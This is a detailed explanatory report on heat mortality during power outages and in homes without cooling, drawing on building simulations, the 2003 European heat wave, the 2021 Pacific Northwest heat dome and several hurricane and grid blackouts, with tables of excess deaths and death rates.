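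The threshold behind those percentages is quite low, so they are not a forecast of mass casualties. Georgia Tech's *NSF Three City Heat and Electrical Failure Adaptation Study* indicates that the researchers sorted homes by heat index, a US weather-service measure that combines temperature and humidity. Cool Coalition's *A Growing Summertime Risk for Cities* (2021), which reprints a press report on the work, says that about 70% of Atlanta's residents would face indoor conditions of 32 °C or more, the level at which the service considers heat exhaustion and heat stroke possible. If the 32 °C is a heat index, as seems likely, a room at 29 °C and 70% humidity would reach it. Many people in hot countries live in such rooms all summer, though a frail person who is used to air conditioning may still be in danger in one.

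The 2023 paper by the same group gives average temperatures, taking account of where people spend their time.

| | Atlanta | Detroit | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdoor range in the heat wave | 25–36 °C | 22–35 °C | 32–45 °C |
| Average exposure, power on | 25.9 °C | 25.3 °C | 26.3 °C |
| Average exposure, power off | 28.1 °C | 26.9 °C | 32.7 °C |

Losing power raised average exposure by about 2 °C in Atlanta and Detroit and by more than 6 °C in Phoenix. The rise was smallest in Detroit, partly because many of its residents already lacked central air conditioning. These averages cover five days, including the nights, and they understate the effect of a long blackout because the simulation began to restore power after 48 hours, starting with homes nearest the substations. In a longer blackout in the same weather, Phoenix homes would warm towards the outdoor average of more than 37 °C,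 plus any heat gained from the sun. Stone and colleagues also assumed that residents would open their windows whenever it helped, which is probably optimistic.

Stone gave a much higher figure for Phoenix in CBS News' *Summer heat waves could cause more blackouts than ever*, saying that everyone there would face temperatures "well over 100 degrees, 115 degrees in their homes", or about 46 °C. That is slightly above the highest outdoor temperature in the 2023 simulation, so it can only describe the worst homes late in the afternoon. How many homes get that hot, and for how long, matters because 46.4 °C at 10% humidity is the six-hour limit that Vanos and colleagues calculated for women over 65.

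Measurements from ordinary heat waves, when the grid was working, provide a partial check on the models. *Indoor Temperatures in the 2018 Heat Wave in Quebec, Canada* used smart thermostat readings and found that many homes without air conditioning spent long periods above 26 °C, both on heat-wave days and on other days. These homes were a little more than 1 °C warmer on heat-wave days, which fits the idea that buildings smooth out a short hot spell. However, the comparison included only six official heat-wave days, and households with smart thermostats are unlikely to be the poorest.

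The most detailed housing study covers Austin, Texas. Researchers matched each of the city's 213,626 single-family homes to one of 717 building models by age, size, windows, roof and foundation, then simulated a three-day blackout with outdoor temperatures above 43 °C (UT Jackson School of Geosciences, *When Blackouts Occur During Heat Waves, Austin Homes Pose Major Risk*). Conditions posed a significant risk of death to an elderly occupant in 85% of the homes, and to a younger occupant in about 15%. The share of occupants who would die could be far smaller than the share of homes that become dangerous.

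Neighbouring houses often differed sharply. Newer, well-insulated homes mostly stayed survivable for an elderly person throughout, while many older ones became dangerous almost immediately. Nagy, who led the study, worries about the homes in between, which warmed a little more each day. Their occupants might decide to stay after a tolerable first night and be in serious trouble by the third.

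## Heat waves where few homes are cooled: Europe in 2003 and since

Building models can estimate how many homes become dangerous in a blackout, but not how many of the people inside die. The closest evidence on deaths comes from heat waves in places with little air conditioning, of which the European heat wave of 2003 is the best documented. The power largely stayed on that summer, so 2003 is evidence of how an ageing population in a temperate climate fares in severe heat when few homes have cooling.

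Most Europeans had no air conditioner at home in 2003, so a blackout during the heat wave would not have made their bedrooms much hotter. But it would have stopped their fans and made it harder to call for help, so a long blackout would probably have increased the number of deaths.

### Counting the dead across Europe

*Death toll exceeded 70,000 in Europe during the summer of 2003* (Robine, Cheung and colleagues, 2008) provides the standard count. It compares daily deaths by region in 16 countries from June to September 2003 with the average for the same days in 1998–2002. Four of the countries (Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark and Poland) largely escaped the heat and served as controls. The other twelve had 71,449 more deaths than usual, an increase of 7%. Women accounted for 65% of the excess.

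| Country | Extra deaths, June and July | Extra deaths, August | Extra deaths, June to September | Increase over the four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 9,592 | 9,713 | 20,089 | 11.6% |
| France | 3,188 | 15,251 | 19,490 | 11.8% |
| Spain | 7,019 | 6,461 | 15,090 | 13.7% |
| Germany | 1,801 | 7,295 | 9,355 | 3.6% |
| Portugal | 320 | 2,196 | 2,696 | 8.7% |
| Belgium | 301 | 438 | 1,175 | 3.6% |
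| Switzerland | 440 | 469 | 1,039 | 5.5% |
| Netherlands | 89 | 578 | 965 | 2.2% |
| Croatia | 350 | 269 | 788 | 5.0% |
| England and Wales | −1,584 | 1,987 | 301 | 0.2% |
| Slovenia | 75 | 144 | 289 | 5.0% |
| Luxembourg | 60 | 75 | 170 | 14.3% |

Deaths peaked three times. The first, on 13 June, was mainly in Italy and Croatia. The second, from 16 to 21 July, affected most of western Europe, and the third and largest came on 12 and 13 August. More than 21,000 of the summer's extra deaths occurred before August, and outside the Netherlands almost nobody noticed them at the time. Italy and France had nearly the same number of extra deaths over the summer, but Italy's were spread over three months while most of France's occurred within a fortnight. In the week of 10 to 16 August, deaths were 96.5% above normal in France and between 40% and 50% above normal in Portugal, Italy, Spain and Luxembourg.

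The baseline is a plain average of earlier years and is not adjusted for ageing or population growth, so it could be wrong. For the twelve countries together, it seems to have been close. Their deaths between January and May 2003 were only 0.2% above it, and summer deaths in the control countries were 1% below their own baseline. Estimates for single countries are less certain. Deaths in Germany were already 2.6% above baseline before the summer began, so some of its 9,355 extra deaths may have been unrelated to heat, although the 11% jump in August is hard to explain without it. The count also leaves out Greece, Bulgaria, Romania and much of the Balkans, for which Robine and colleagues had no data.

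For several years the usual figure for Europe was about half as large. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the United Nations' climate science panel, put the total at around 35,000. The Earth Policy Institute, an American research group, had reached the same number in October 2003 by adding the figure from a French report to other early figures, according to People and Planet's *people and climate change*.

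These totals were low mainly because they added up studies that covered different places and weeks. *Excess mortality related to the August 2003 heat wave in France* (Fouillet, Rey and colleagues, 2006) listed counts from six other countries, which together with the French deaths come to between 30,000 and 33,000. But the Italian count, 3,134 deaths, covered only 21 cities, and there was no German figure. National data later published by Italy's statistics office showed more than 18,000 extra deaths compared with the summer of 2002. Using a common method didn't raise every country's figure. Robine and colleagues found 965 deaths in the Netherlands, fewer than the 1,400 to 2,200 that Dutch researchers had estimated.

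### Two weeks in France

On 1 August 2003, the average daily high across France was close to its normal 25 °C. By 5 August it had reached 37 °C, and it stayed at 36 or 37 °C until the 13th. Deaths first rose clearly above their usual range on 4 August. *How emergency departments might alert for prehospital heat-related excess mortality?* (Claessens, Taupin and colleagues, 2006) reports about 300 more deaths than expected that day. The daily excess reached 1,193 on the 8th and 2,200 on the 12th. It fell to 988 by the 14th as the heat eased, and deaths were back to normal from the 19th.

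Afternoon temperatures barely changed between 5 and 12 August, yet daily deaths kept rising. Heat was building up in homes, in people's bodies, or both. A forecast based on temperature alone would have missed most of the increase.

By 20 August there had been 14,729 more deaths than normal, an increase of 55%, according to the final count by Fouillet and colleagues. Many sources still quote an early estimate of 14,800 excess deaths and a 60% increase. The excess was about one death for every 4,000 people in less than three weeks, in a country of some 60 million.

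Paris and its surroundings suffered most. In the first 20 days of August, deaths were 149% above normal in the city and 174% above normal in the suburbs next to it. On 12 August, deaths in the Paris region were more than five times the usual number.

City heat cannot be the whole explanation, though. The region south-west of Paris has no major city and was the second worst hit, with deaths 104% above normal. On the Mediterranean, Atlantic and Channel coasts, the increase was only about 20%. Fouillet and colleagues found that the toll broadly followed the number of days when both daytime and night-time temperatures were far above the local norm.

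How unusual the heat was also mattered in the rest of Europe. *The impact of heat waves on mortality in 9 European cities* (D'Ippoliti, Michelozzi and colleagues, 2010) defined a heat wave by each city's own temperature records and looked at deaths among people aged 65 and over. In 2003, deaths on heat-wave days were 105.5% higher than on other summer days in Paris and 43.8% higher in London. In other years, heat waves raised deaths in those two cities by about a tenth at most. Athens had neither unusual heat nor unusual mortality in 2003.

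The apparent temperature, which combines heat and humidity, was about 31 °C or higher on the hottest tenth of London's days that summer. The equivalent threshold in Athens was nearly 38 °C. Many of the Londoners who died were exposed to weather that Athenians would have considered mild. Londoners and Athenians differed in their bodies, habits and buildings, and the study could not separate the effects of these differences.

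#### What the hospitals saw

The Paris public hospitals recorded more than 2,600 extra emergency visits and 1,900 extra admissions, in a month when they usually close beds for the holidays. But Claessens and colleagues found that the number of visits was a poor warning sign. At two central Paris hospitals, 3,851 adults came to the emergency department between 3 and 19 August 2003, compared with 3,580 in the same days of 2002, and the researchers attributed the increase more to a yearly trend than to the heat. More patients than in 2002 were over 70, more had a temperature above 39 °C, and more needed a hospital bed.

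Only 18 of the patients with heat-related conditions died in those two departments. Most of the frailest people had died before anyone sent them to hospital. France had no system for monitoring emergency data in real time, and it counted deaths from certificates that were slow to process. The health authorities therefore learned of the disaster late, even though the country's telephones and computers were working.

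#### What the certificates said

Doctors certified 3,306 deaths in the first 20 days of August as heat stroke, hyperthermia (overheating) or dehydration. This was twenty times the usual number but equal to only 22% of the excess deaths, so even during a widely reported national emergency, a count of certified heat deaths would have missed more than three quarters of the toll. Circulatory disease accounted for another 3,004 extra deaths, respiratory disease for 1,365 and diseases of the nervous system for 1,001. There were also 1,741 extra deaths from ill-defined conditions, a category that includes many people found dead at home.

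### Who died, and in what housing

The risk rose steadily with age. Deaths were 19% above normal among people aged 35 to 44 and 100% above among those aged 95 and over. People aged 75 and over accounted for 11,731 of the 14,729 extra deaths, but 2,930 were among people aged 35 to 74. Far more women than men died, mostly because there are more women at the oldest ages. Fouillet and colleagues also found that, from age 55 upwards, women's mortality ratio was about 15% higher than that of men the same age.

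Deaths rose by 74% in private homes and 91% in retirement homes, compared with 45% in public hospitals. Single people fared much worse than married people of the same age, with widowed and divorced people in between. This may be because nobody was there to bring water, open a window or notice confusion, although people who live alone can also already be poorer or sicker.

Deaths rose in retirement homes, so company and staff were not enough to protect residents in an overheated building. Staff did have some effect on who died. *Heat-related deaths in social care in England* cites evidence that French care homes concentrated on their most fragile residents during the heat wave, and that less frail residents then made up most of the excess deaths.

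*August 2003 Heat Wave in France* (Vandentorren, Bretin and colleagues, 2006) provides the main evidence on housing for people living in their own homes. It is a case-control study, which compares people who died with similar people who survived to find how they differed. The cases were people aged 65 or over who lived at home and died between 8 and 13 August from any cause except accidents, suicide or complications of surgery. The researchers matched each case with a survivor of the same age and sex from the same area. Interviewers asked about health, habits and the dwelling, and the researchers used satellite images to assess how hot the surroundings of each building were.

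Santé publique France's *Study of Risk Factors for Death Among Older Adults Living at Home* (2004), the official account of the research, reports that the cases came from Paris, neighbouring Val-de-Marne, Orléans and Tours. All had been at home since at least 4 August, so the study measured the effect of where they had spent the heat wave.

Lack of mobility and some existing illnesses were major risk factors. Those who died were more likely to have lived in homes without thermal insulation and to have had a bedroom on the top floor, directly under the roof. Hotter surroundings also raised the risk. People who dressed lightly or used some means of cooling themselves were less likely to die.

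The housing results fit the Phoenix simulations by Rajput and colleagues, in which uninsulated roofs let in a lot of heat. Many victims in Paris lived in small, badly ventilated flats under zinc roofs.

The mobility result is harder to interpret. People who cannot leave their bed cannot move to a cooler room or fetch a drink, but they are also likely to be seriously ill, and the illness may account for part of the risk. Relatives or neighbours had to answer interview questions for the dead, while many survivors could answer for themselves, which weakens the comparison. A case-control study can show that top-floor bedrooms were dangerous, but not what share of the people who slept in them died, so it provides no death rate to apply to top floors in another city.

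### Were the deaths only brought forward?

If most of the toll was mortality displacement, meaning the heat killed people who would have died within weeks anyway, the toll would overstate the harm, and deaths should have dropped below normal in the following weeks. Fouillet and colleagues found no such drop. Daily deaths in France stayed within their normal range from 19 August to 30 November for both sexes and in every age group, region and place of death, including retirement homes.

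At the rate expected for August, about 1,340 deaths a day, France would have had roughly 139,000 deaths over those 104 days. If all 14,729 victims would have died by the end of November even without the heat, deaths in that period would have been about 10% below normal, an obvious drop. If only one in ten had been that close to death, the drop would have been about 1%, which would be hard to distinguish from a small error in the expected number. The data therefore rule out displacement as the main explanation but are consistent with a modest amount of it.

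Robine and colleagues found 8,382 more deaths than usual in the twelve countries between October and December, so there was no overall deficit. Germany, Italy and Switzerland had small deficits, the largest being 2.7% in Germany. But deaths also fell by 3.6% in Poland, a control country mostly outside the heat wave, so an autumn drop of this size can happen without a heat wave before it.

Two French researchers proposed that the deficit came in the first months of 2004, when unusually few people died in France. Robine and colleagues cite later work against this idea, which found that the regions with the lowest mortality in 2004 were not those the heat had hit hardest. Displacement may be more common in milder heat. After the French heat wave of July 2006, deaths fell slightly below normal in some cities, mainly Paris, Lyon and Lille.

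### Why ordinary risk curves missed half the deaths

Exposure-response curves are the usual tool for predicting deaths from a heat wave, and August 2003 was a severe test of them. In *Quantifying the contributions of climate change and adaptation to mortality*, Callahan, Trok and colleagues (2025) fitted a standard curve to French deaths from 1980 to 2002 and used it to predict deaths in August 2003. The curve predicted 7,222 deaths, 55% fewer than their own estimate of 15,945 excess deaths for the whole month.

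The standard curve adds up the effects of recent days as if each acted separately. Callahan and colleagues then let the effect of a hot day depend on the temperature of the day before. In the data from before 2003, a day averaging 30 °C increased deaths by 76% if it followed a day averaging 20 °C, and by 136% if it followed another at 30 °C. These averages cover 24 hours, so a 30 °C day includes a very warm night. With this change, the prediction rose to 14,957 deaths, close to the actual number, though it was still too low on 12 and 13 August.

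*Impact of the 2003 heatwave on all-cause mortality in 9 French cities* (2006) found 3,096 deaths beyond those explained by the usual effects of temperature and air pollution. But many studies of ordinary heat waves have found that consecutive hot days do little more harm than the same days would do separately. The two findings are compatible if the extra harm appears only when the heat is both extreme and long. Overloaded health services and high ozone levels may also have added to the deaths in 2003, and their effects are hard to separate statistically from the effect of consecutive hot days.

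A long energy cutoff in hot weather would expose people to many consecutive days without relief from the heat, so a curve fitted to normal summers could underestimate the deaths by half or more.

### What changed after 2003

France introduced a national heat plan in 2004. When forecast temperatures exceed a local threshold for several days, social services call or visit vulnerable people, hospitals and nursing homes bring in more staff, and radio and television broadcast advice. Nursing homes also installed more air conditioning.

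The first test came in July 2006, France's warmest July since at least 1950. In *Has the impact of heat waves on mortality changed in France*, Fouillet, Rey and colleagues (2008) reported about 2,100 extra deaths, compared with the 6,452 predicted by a model of the earlier relationship between heat and mortality.

Most French homes still had no air conditioning in 2006, so home cooling can hardly explain a reduction of two thirds within three years. Awareness is a plausible reason. In a survey of 1,240 people after the heat wave, 63% said they had taken steps to protect themselves, and 73% said they had tried to protect elderly relatives or friends, such as by visiting or phoning them.

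Evidence that the official plan saved lives is weaker. In *Quantification of the heat wave effect on mortality in nine French cities*, Pascal, Le Tertre and Saoudi (2012) compared days on which the authorities had activated the plan with other days. After allowing for the weather, they found 3.3% fewer deaths on the active days, but the uncertainty ranged from a 10.3% reduction to a 4.4% increase. They note that the 2006 heat was milder, with highs that peaked at 38.3 °C in Toulouse, whereas the nine cities had seen 39 to 40.5 °C in 2003. Some of the improvement may have occurred because the heat never reached the level at which deaths multiply.

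Le Havre, on the Channel coast, was cooler than most of the other cities in 2006, but the heat was very unusual for the town, and its death toll relative to population was the highest of the nine.

Callahan and colleagues fitted new curves to a longer record of deaths, from 2004 to 2019, and found that French people had become much less sensitive to heat. Two consecutive days averaging 30 °C now increased deaths by 46%, compared with 136% before. They then used a neural network trained on climate models to estimate how hot the weather pattern of August 2003 would be at different levels of global warming. The table gives the resulting estimates of heat deaths in France.

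| Average global temperature that year, compared with pre-industrial times | With the sensitivity of 1980–2002 | With the sensitivity of 2004–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.8 °C (as in 2003) | 14,957 | 3,936 |
| +1.5 °C (as in 2024) | 26,842 | 6,192 |
| +2 °C | 39,707 | 8,164 |

In today's climate, the weather of August 2003 would kill about 6,200 people in France, 77% fewer than if nothing had changed since 2003. Daily deaths would still peak at 38% above average.

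The lower figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from applying a curve to weather more extreme than most of the days used to estimate it. The earlier standard curve missed half the deaths of 2003 for the same reason. At some combinations of high temperatures, the new curve even implies that heat slightly protects people, which Callahan and colleagues attribute to a shortage of data.

It is also unclear how much of this protection would remain in a power cut. *Community-level risk factors for temperature-related mortality in France* reports that about 25% of French households had air conditioning in 2020. Those households would lose their cooling at once, as would nursing homes without backup power. Warnings by television and telephone might fail within hours or days. People would still know to drink, close the shutters by day and check on elderly neighbours. No one has measured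 how much of the 77% comes from machines and how much from habits, so deaths in a blackout could fall anywhere between the two columns of the table, and possibly above them.

### European summers since 2022

Heat still kills tens of thousands of Europeans in a bad summer. Lozano-Montoya, Ruiz-Huerta and Gómez-Pavón (2025), in *Climate change and the health of older adults in Europe*, put the toll at about 60,000 in 2022 and 48,000 in 2023, with the highest death rates in southern countries such as Greece, Italy and Spain. People aged 80 and over died at almost nine times the rate of those aged 65 to 79. Janoš and colleagues (2025), in *Heat-related mortality in Europe during 2024*, estimated about 62,800 deaths in summer 2024 and raised the estimates for the two earlier summers to about 67,900 and 50,800. For 2025, researchers at Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene and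 Tropical Medicine estimated 24,400 heat deaths between June and August in 854 European cities. The lower figure doesn't mean that 2025 was a mild year, because it leaves out smaller towns and the countryside.

These numbers measure something different from the 70,000 deaths of 2003. They come from exposure-response curves and include heat deaths on every day warmer than the minimum-mortality temperature, even in an ordinary week of July. Robine and colleagues counted only deaths above the average of earlier summers, which already included the usual heat deaths. The recent estimates also cover more countries. A summer with 60,000 deaths by the newer method was therefore less deadly than 2003.

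In England, the risk of dying on hot days is normally greater for care home residents than for the general population, but this was not so during the widely reported heat wave of July 2022. The researchers think staff may have taken effective precautions for those few days.

### The Pacific Northwest in 2021

In late June 2021, a heat wave lasting about a week struck the Pacific coast of Canada and the northern United States, another temperate region with little air conditioning. The village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C, a Canadian record. Most homes in greater Vancouver had no air conditioning, and *Analysis of community deaths during the catastrophic 2021 heat dome* (Henderson et al., 2022) found that deaths in the community there rose by 440%.

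In British Columbia, which had a little over five million people, about 740 more people than usual died during the heat. That is about 14 extra deaths per 100,000 people in one week, compared with about 25 per 100,000 in France over three weeks in 2003.

The province's coroners investigated the deaths individually and attributed 619 of them to heat, over 80% of the excess. French death certificates had accounted for 22% of the excess there. Coroners can evidently find most heat deaths when they look for them, but they need time, staff and access to the homes, which would all be scarce in a long energy cutoff.

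The findings in *Extreme Heat and Human Mortality* (2022) closely resemble the French ones. Of the 619 people whose deaths it covers, 98% died indoors, 67% were aged 70 or over and 56% lived alone. Most had no air conditioner or fan in use that could cope with the heat.

Mental illness was a stronger risk factor than most physical diseases. Lee and colleagues (2023) compared the medical records of people who died during the heat wave with those of people who died in the same weeks of earlier years. The odds of having schizophrenia were about three times as high among those who died in the heat wave. Antipsychotic drugs may explain part of this, but many people with schizophrenia are also poor and isolated, and some do not recognise that they are overheating. Lists of vulnerable residents based on age alone would miss many people with schizophrenia.

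## Deaths recorded during power cuts in hot weather

Most of the people who died in the heat waves in Europe in 2003 and British Columbia in 2021 had no air conditioning. A summer blackout in a hot American or Japanese city, by contrast, takes cooling away from people who rely on it. There are good records of deaths for only a few such blackouts. The best-studied ones lasted from about a day to about a week, most of them in ordinary summer heat.

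### A day without power in New York

On 14 August 2003, a grid failure blacked out an area from New York City to Ontario where 55 million people lived. About eight million of them lived in New York City, where the temperature had passed 32 °C that day. According to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*, the power failed at about 4:10 pm. It returned to some neighbourhoods by early the next morning and to the whole city by that evening.

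In *Lights out*, Anderson and Bell (2012) compared deaths during the blackout with the number expected from a statistical model. They fitted the model to the city's deaths from 1987 to 2005 and allowed for weather, season and long-term trends. Deaths from disease were 25% higher than expected, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 12% to 41%. Accidental deaths were 122% higher, with an interval of 28% to 287%.

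In a conference abstract of the same work, Anderson and Bell put the excess at about 90 deaths. They found no sign of mortality displacement, as the risk of death stayed slightly raised for the rest of August. Fox News' *Spike in deaths blamed on 2003 NYC power outage* breaks the excess down into 38 deaths from cardiovascular disease, 3 from respiratory disease, 37 from other diseases and 12 from accidents. The city's health department had attributed only six deaths to the blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide.

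It is unclear how many of the 90 died of heat. The model already adjusted for the weather, so these deaths are in addition to those a warm day would normally cause in a city with working air conditioning. Lost cooling could explain some of them, but so could other effects of the blackout. Ambulances were slower, most pharmacies had closed, lifts stopped, and many high-rise flats had no running water. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a review, reports that people aged 65 to 74 were the most vulnerable. Heat usually kills the very old at the highest rate, so this suggests that climbing stairs and missing treatment also mattered. Most homes also went without cooling for only one night and part of a day.

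The blackout of 28 April 2025, when Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours in mild weather, gives a rough comparison. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, estimated 147 excess deaths in Spain over three days, 4.2% more than expected. The interval ran from −35 to 330, so chance could explain the total, but the increase of 7.9% among people aged 65 to 84 was clearer. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* covers several countries and finds about 160 excess deaths beyond the seven that Spain officially confirmed. It suggests delayed emergency care and interrupted treatment as possible causes. Power cuts can evidently cause deaths even in mild weather. New York's increase was far larger, at 28%, but its blackout also lasted longer and ran through a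 night, so the difference can't be attributed to temperature alone.

New York also had two smaller blackouts during heat waves, in northern Manhattan in July 1999 and western Queens in July 2006. Each affected roughly 200,000 residents, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*. The NYC Health Department also found more deaths than expected around these outages, but neither increase was statistically significant. At the city's normal death rate, about four people a day would die in a population that size, so even a 50% increase would add only two deaths a day.

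### Florida nursing homes after Hurricane Irma

Hurricane Irma reached Florida on 10 September 2017 and cut power to 6.7 million customers. A customer is a metered home or business, so about twice as many people lost power. September afternoons in southern Florida usually reach 31 or 32 °C.

The Rehabilitation Center at Hollywood Hills, a nursing home near Miami with about 150 beds, lost power to its air conditioning in the storm but was otherwise unaffected. Temperatures inside rose to dangerous levels and 12 residents died, although a hospital across the street had working air conditioning. A medical examiner ruled heat exposure the primary cause of many of these deaths.

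Hollywood Hills was an extreme case. For a broader picture, Skarha, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, followed 54,095 nursing home residents in Florida aged 65 and over. About half lived in the 299 homes that reported losing power, and the rest in 292 homes that did not. All the homes went through the same hurricane, so the comparison partly separates the effect of the outage from that of the storm.

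Residents of homes that lost power had 25% higher odds of dying within seven days (interval 5% to 48%) and 12% higher odds of dying within 30 days (2% to 23%). They were slightly older and sicker to begin with, and the analysis adjusted for the homes' characteristics but not the residents'. Age probably explains little of the result, because the seven-day increase was 18% to 25% in every age group.

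The outage appears to have done more than bring deaths forward by a few days. The 25% increase over seven days equals nearly two days' worth of normal deaths, and the 12% increase over 30 days equals more than three and a half days' worth. Extra deaths therefore seem to have continued after the first week, though the intervals are too wide to be sure.

The study probably understates the danger of a hot building with no power at all. Skarha and colleagues did not know which homes had generators, and most homes did not report how long their outage lasted. Of the 206 homes that gave a date for their power loss, 63 reported an outage of more than two days. The study also left out 85 homes that had evacuated, because no one knew whether residents had power where they went.

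Power loss did not increase hospital admissions overall, and the only age group with a rise was residents aged 65 to 74, at 16%. Skarha and colleagues suggest that staff may have sent younger residents to hospital first, while older and frailer ones stayed in the heat. Paris hospitals also saw few of the frailest victims during the 2003 heat wave.

Florida now requires nursing homes to have backup power and enough fuel to run air conditioning for at least 96 hours. The alternative, evacuating residents, is also risky. In four earlier hurricanes, residents who evacuated were more likely to die than those who stayed. Twelve residents died in 2021 after seven Louisiana nursing homes evacuated to a warehouse.

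Gao and Wang (2023), in *Anticipating older populations’ health risk exacerbated by compound disasters*, studied monthly deaths from heart disease and stroke among older people in each Florida county from 2000 to 2019. Hurricane outages were associated with about 5% more of these deaths when they occurred alone and 11% more when extreme heat occurred in the same month. This is weak evidence that heat makes outages deadlier, because in the same model, extreme heat is associated with fewer deaths. The monthly data may be too coarse to separate the effect of heat from that of the seasons.

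### Heat illness and deaths around Tokyo

A typhoon struck the area around Tokyo on 9 September 2019, when the daily average temperature was about 28 °C. More than nine in ten households there had air conditioning. Yamasaki, Kamada and colleagues (2024), in *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage*, studied 136 fire-service districts in seven prefectures, excluding Tokyo itself, which had no suitable ambulance data. The typhoon cut power in 46 of the districts, and the study recorded 93,200 household outages.

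Ambulance journeys for heat illness doubled in the affected districts relative to the others over the first three days (ratio 2.01, interval 1.42 to 2.84). They stayed about double for another three days, then returned to normal. Deaths from all causes rose by 11% in the first three days (interval 2% to 22%), with no clear increase afterwards.

Yamasaki and colleagues then tried to isolate the role of heat. They estimated how much electricity each district would normally have used in that weather and compared this with its actual use. In the worst-hit district, consumption fell by 88% on the day of the typhoon. Across all districts, they measured how much the risk rose from a typical summer day averaging 25.7 °C to a hot one averaging 30 °C, and whether it rose more when electricity use was down. A value above 1 in the table means heat raised the risk more than it does with normal power.

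| Outcome | 10% less electricity | 20% less electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance journeys for heat illness | 1.52 (1.16–2.01) | 2.32 (1.41–3.82) |
| Deaths from all causes | 0.98 (0.86–1.11) | 0.95 (0.75–1.22) |

The outage made both younger and older people more likely to fall ill from heat. At 20% less electricity, the ratio was 2.86 for people under 65 and 2.21 for older people.

The figures for deaths show no such effect, but they don't rule out a large one in homes without power. A district that uses 20% less electricity may have one home in five with no power and four with normal power. If a hot day increased deaths by 10% in homes with power and by 50% in homes without, deaths across the district would rise by 18%. The ratio in the table would then be 1.18 ÷ 1.10, or 1.07, which is well within the interval.

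Official records list few heat deaths. Chiba, the prefecture with the worst outages, registered nine disaster-related deaths. Officials linked seven of them to the power outage in general, one to an oxygen device that had no electricity, and one to heat illness along with other effects of the outage. These counts come from investigations of individual deaths to decide on financial support, so they could easily have missed heart attacks.

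### Houston after Hurricane Beryl

Hurricane Beryl struck Texas early on 8 July 2024. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Hurricane Beryl* (2024) reports that outages peaked that afternoon at nearly 2.8 million customers. About a million still had no power four days later, and the department expected repairs in the worst-hit areas to continue into the following week. The National Weather Service recorded heat index values of 38 to 41 °C for several days after the storm.

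An early summary by the National Weather Service listed no heat deaths. It counted seven people killed directly by falling trees and floods and four killed indirectly. In late July, the Associated Press' *Hurricane Beryl death toll in Texas rises to 36* (2024) reported that one county's medical examiner had confirmed nine more deaths, four at least partly due to overheating. One of the heat victims was a 64-year-old woman who used a wheelchair and a feeding tube. Her sister tried to keep her cool at home, but she died on the fourth day without power, according to the Associated Press' *Heat-related deaths climb in Texas after Hurricane Beryl left millions without power* (2024).

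The National Hurricane Center later attributed 45 deaths in Texas to Beryl. Issa, Ramadugu and colleagues had made a similar count for Irma in *Deaths Related to Hurricane Irma* (2018), using death certificates, medical examiners' reports and press reports. The table compares the two counts.

| Cause of death | Irma: Florida, Georgia and North Carolina | Beryl: Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Heat after the loss of air conditioning | 17 | 14 |
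| Medical equipment without power | 3 | 1 |
| Carbon monoxide | 16 | 2 |
| The storm itself, such as floods and falling trees | 11 | 11 |
| Storm preparation, repairs and tree clearing | 15 | 6 |
| Other or unknown | 67 | 11 |
| All deaths | 129 | 45 |

In both hurricanes, more people died of heat than from wind and water. In Irma, however, 14 of the 17 heat deaths occurred in a single care facility. This was apparently Hollywood Hills, although Issa and colleagues do not name it and their count is two higher than the usual one for that facility. Officials attributed only three deaths elsewhere in the three states to the loss of air conditioning.

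The carbon monoxide deaths typically come from generators run indoors or too close to a house, so they depend more on behaviour than on temperature. The "other" group for Irma includes 23 heart deaths that officials blamed on stress. Some of these people may also have been in hot homes.

### Severe heat combined with power cuts

The heat in Karachi in June 2015 was much more severe than in any of these cases. The temperature reached nearly 45 °C during Ramadan, when many people do not drink between dawn and sunset. Neighbourhoods lost electricity for hours at a time, and some lost their water supply because the pumps stopped. The usual estimate is about 1,200 deaths in a city of roughly 15 million, or 8 per 100,000 residents.

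This toll includes people whose electricity stayed on, people who worked or slept outdoors, and many who had never owned an air conditioner, so it can't be used as a death rate for power cuts. The cuts would have stopped fans, which most households relied on, but the total does not show how many people would have lived if the fans had kept running.

In early July 2026, a heat dome (a mass of hot air trapped under high pressure) settled over parts of the central and eastern United States. Williams (2026), in *Unbearable heat suspected in 19 New Jersey deaths*, reports that officials found many of the suspected victims in homes without air conditioning. Storms then cut power to nearly a million homes and businesses as the heat gave way. The 19 deaths are therefore weak evidence of what a blackout does, because many of the suspected victims had no cooling even before the power failed.

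### Why there are so few recorded deaths

Climate Central's *Heat Season Power Outages* (2024) counted 831 major weather-related outages in the United States between May and September from 2000 to 2023. Many major outages end quickly, and the thunderstorms that break power lines often cool the air. Hurricanes can cause longer outages that continue into hot weather, so much of the evidence on deaths comes from them.

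Little of the evidence comes from the hottest places. Only 12 of the 831 outages affected the Southwest, which includes Phoenix, compared with 175 in the South. Stone and colleagues estimated that more than half of the people in Phoenix would need medical attention in their simulated blackout, but no real event comes close to that combination of heat and lost power.

Most outages were also partial. After Beryl, nearly two thirds of the affected customers had power again within four days. People still waiting could often go to a relative's house, a shop or a public cooling centre, and those with cars could sit in the air conditioning. Hospitals ran on generators, and repair crews, fuel and ambulances came from places that still had electricity. A prolonged nationwide cutoff would take away much of this help.

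Poor counting also misses some deaths, particularly after a hurricane, when deaths caused by a hot bedroom are hard to tell from deaths caused by the storm.

### Deaths per 100,000 people without power

Rough death rates can be calculated for five of these events. For the two hurricanes, the calculation assumes slightly more than two people per electricity customer, which gives about 16 million people without power after Irma and 6.5 million after Beryl.

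| Event | Deaths counted | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Irma, 2017 | Certified heat deaths | 0.1 |
| Beryl, 2024 | Certified heat deaths | 0.2 |
| Spain, 2025, in mild weather | Excess deaths over three days | 0.3 |
| Tokyo area, 2019 | Excess deaths over three days | 1.0 |
| New York, 2003 | Excess deaths over about a day | 1.1 |

The Tokyo rate covers everyone in the affected districts, including people who kept their power, so the rate among those who lost it may have been higher. The excess deaths also include deaths from accidents and failures of medical care, whereas the hurricane figures cover only deaths that someone recognised as caused by heat.

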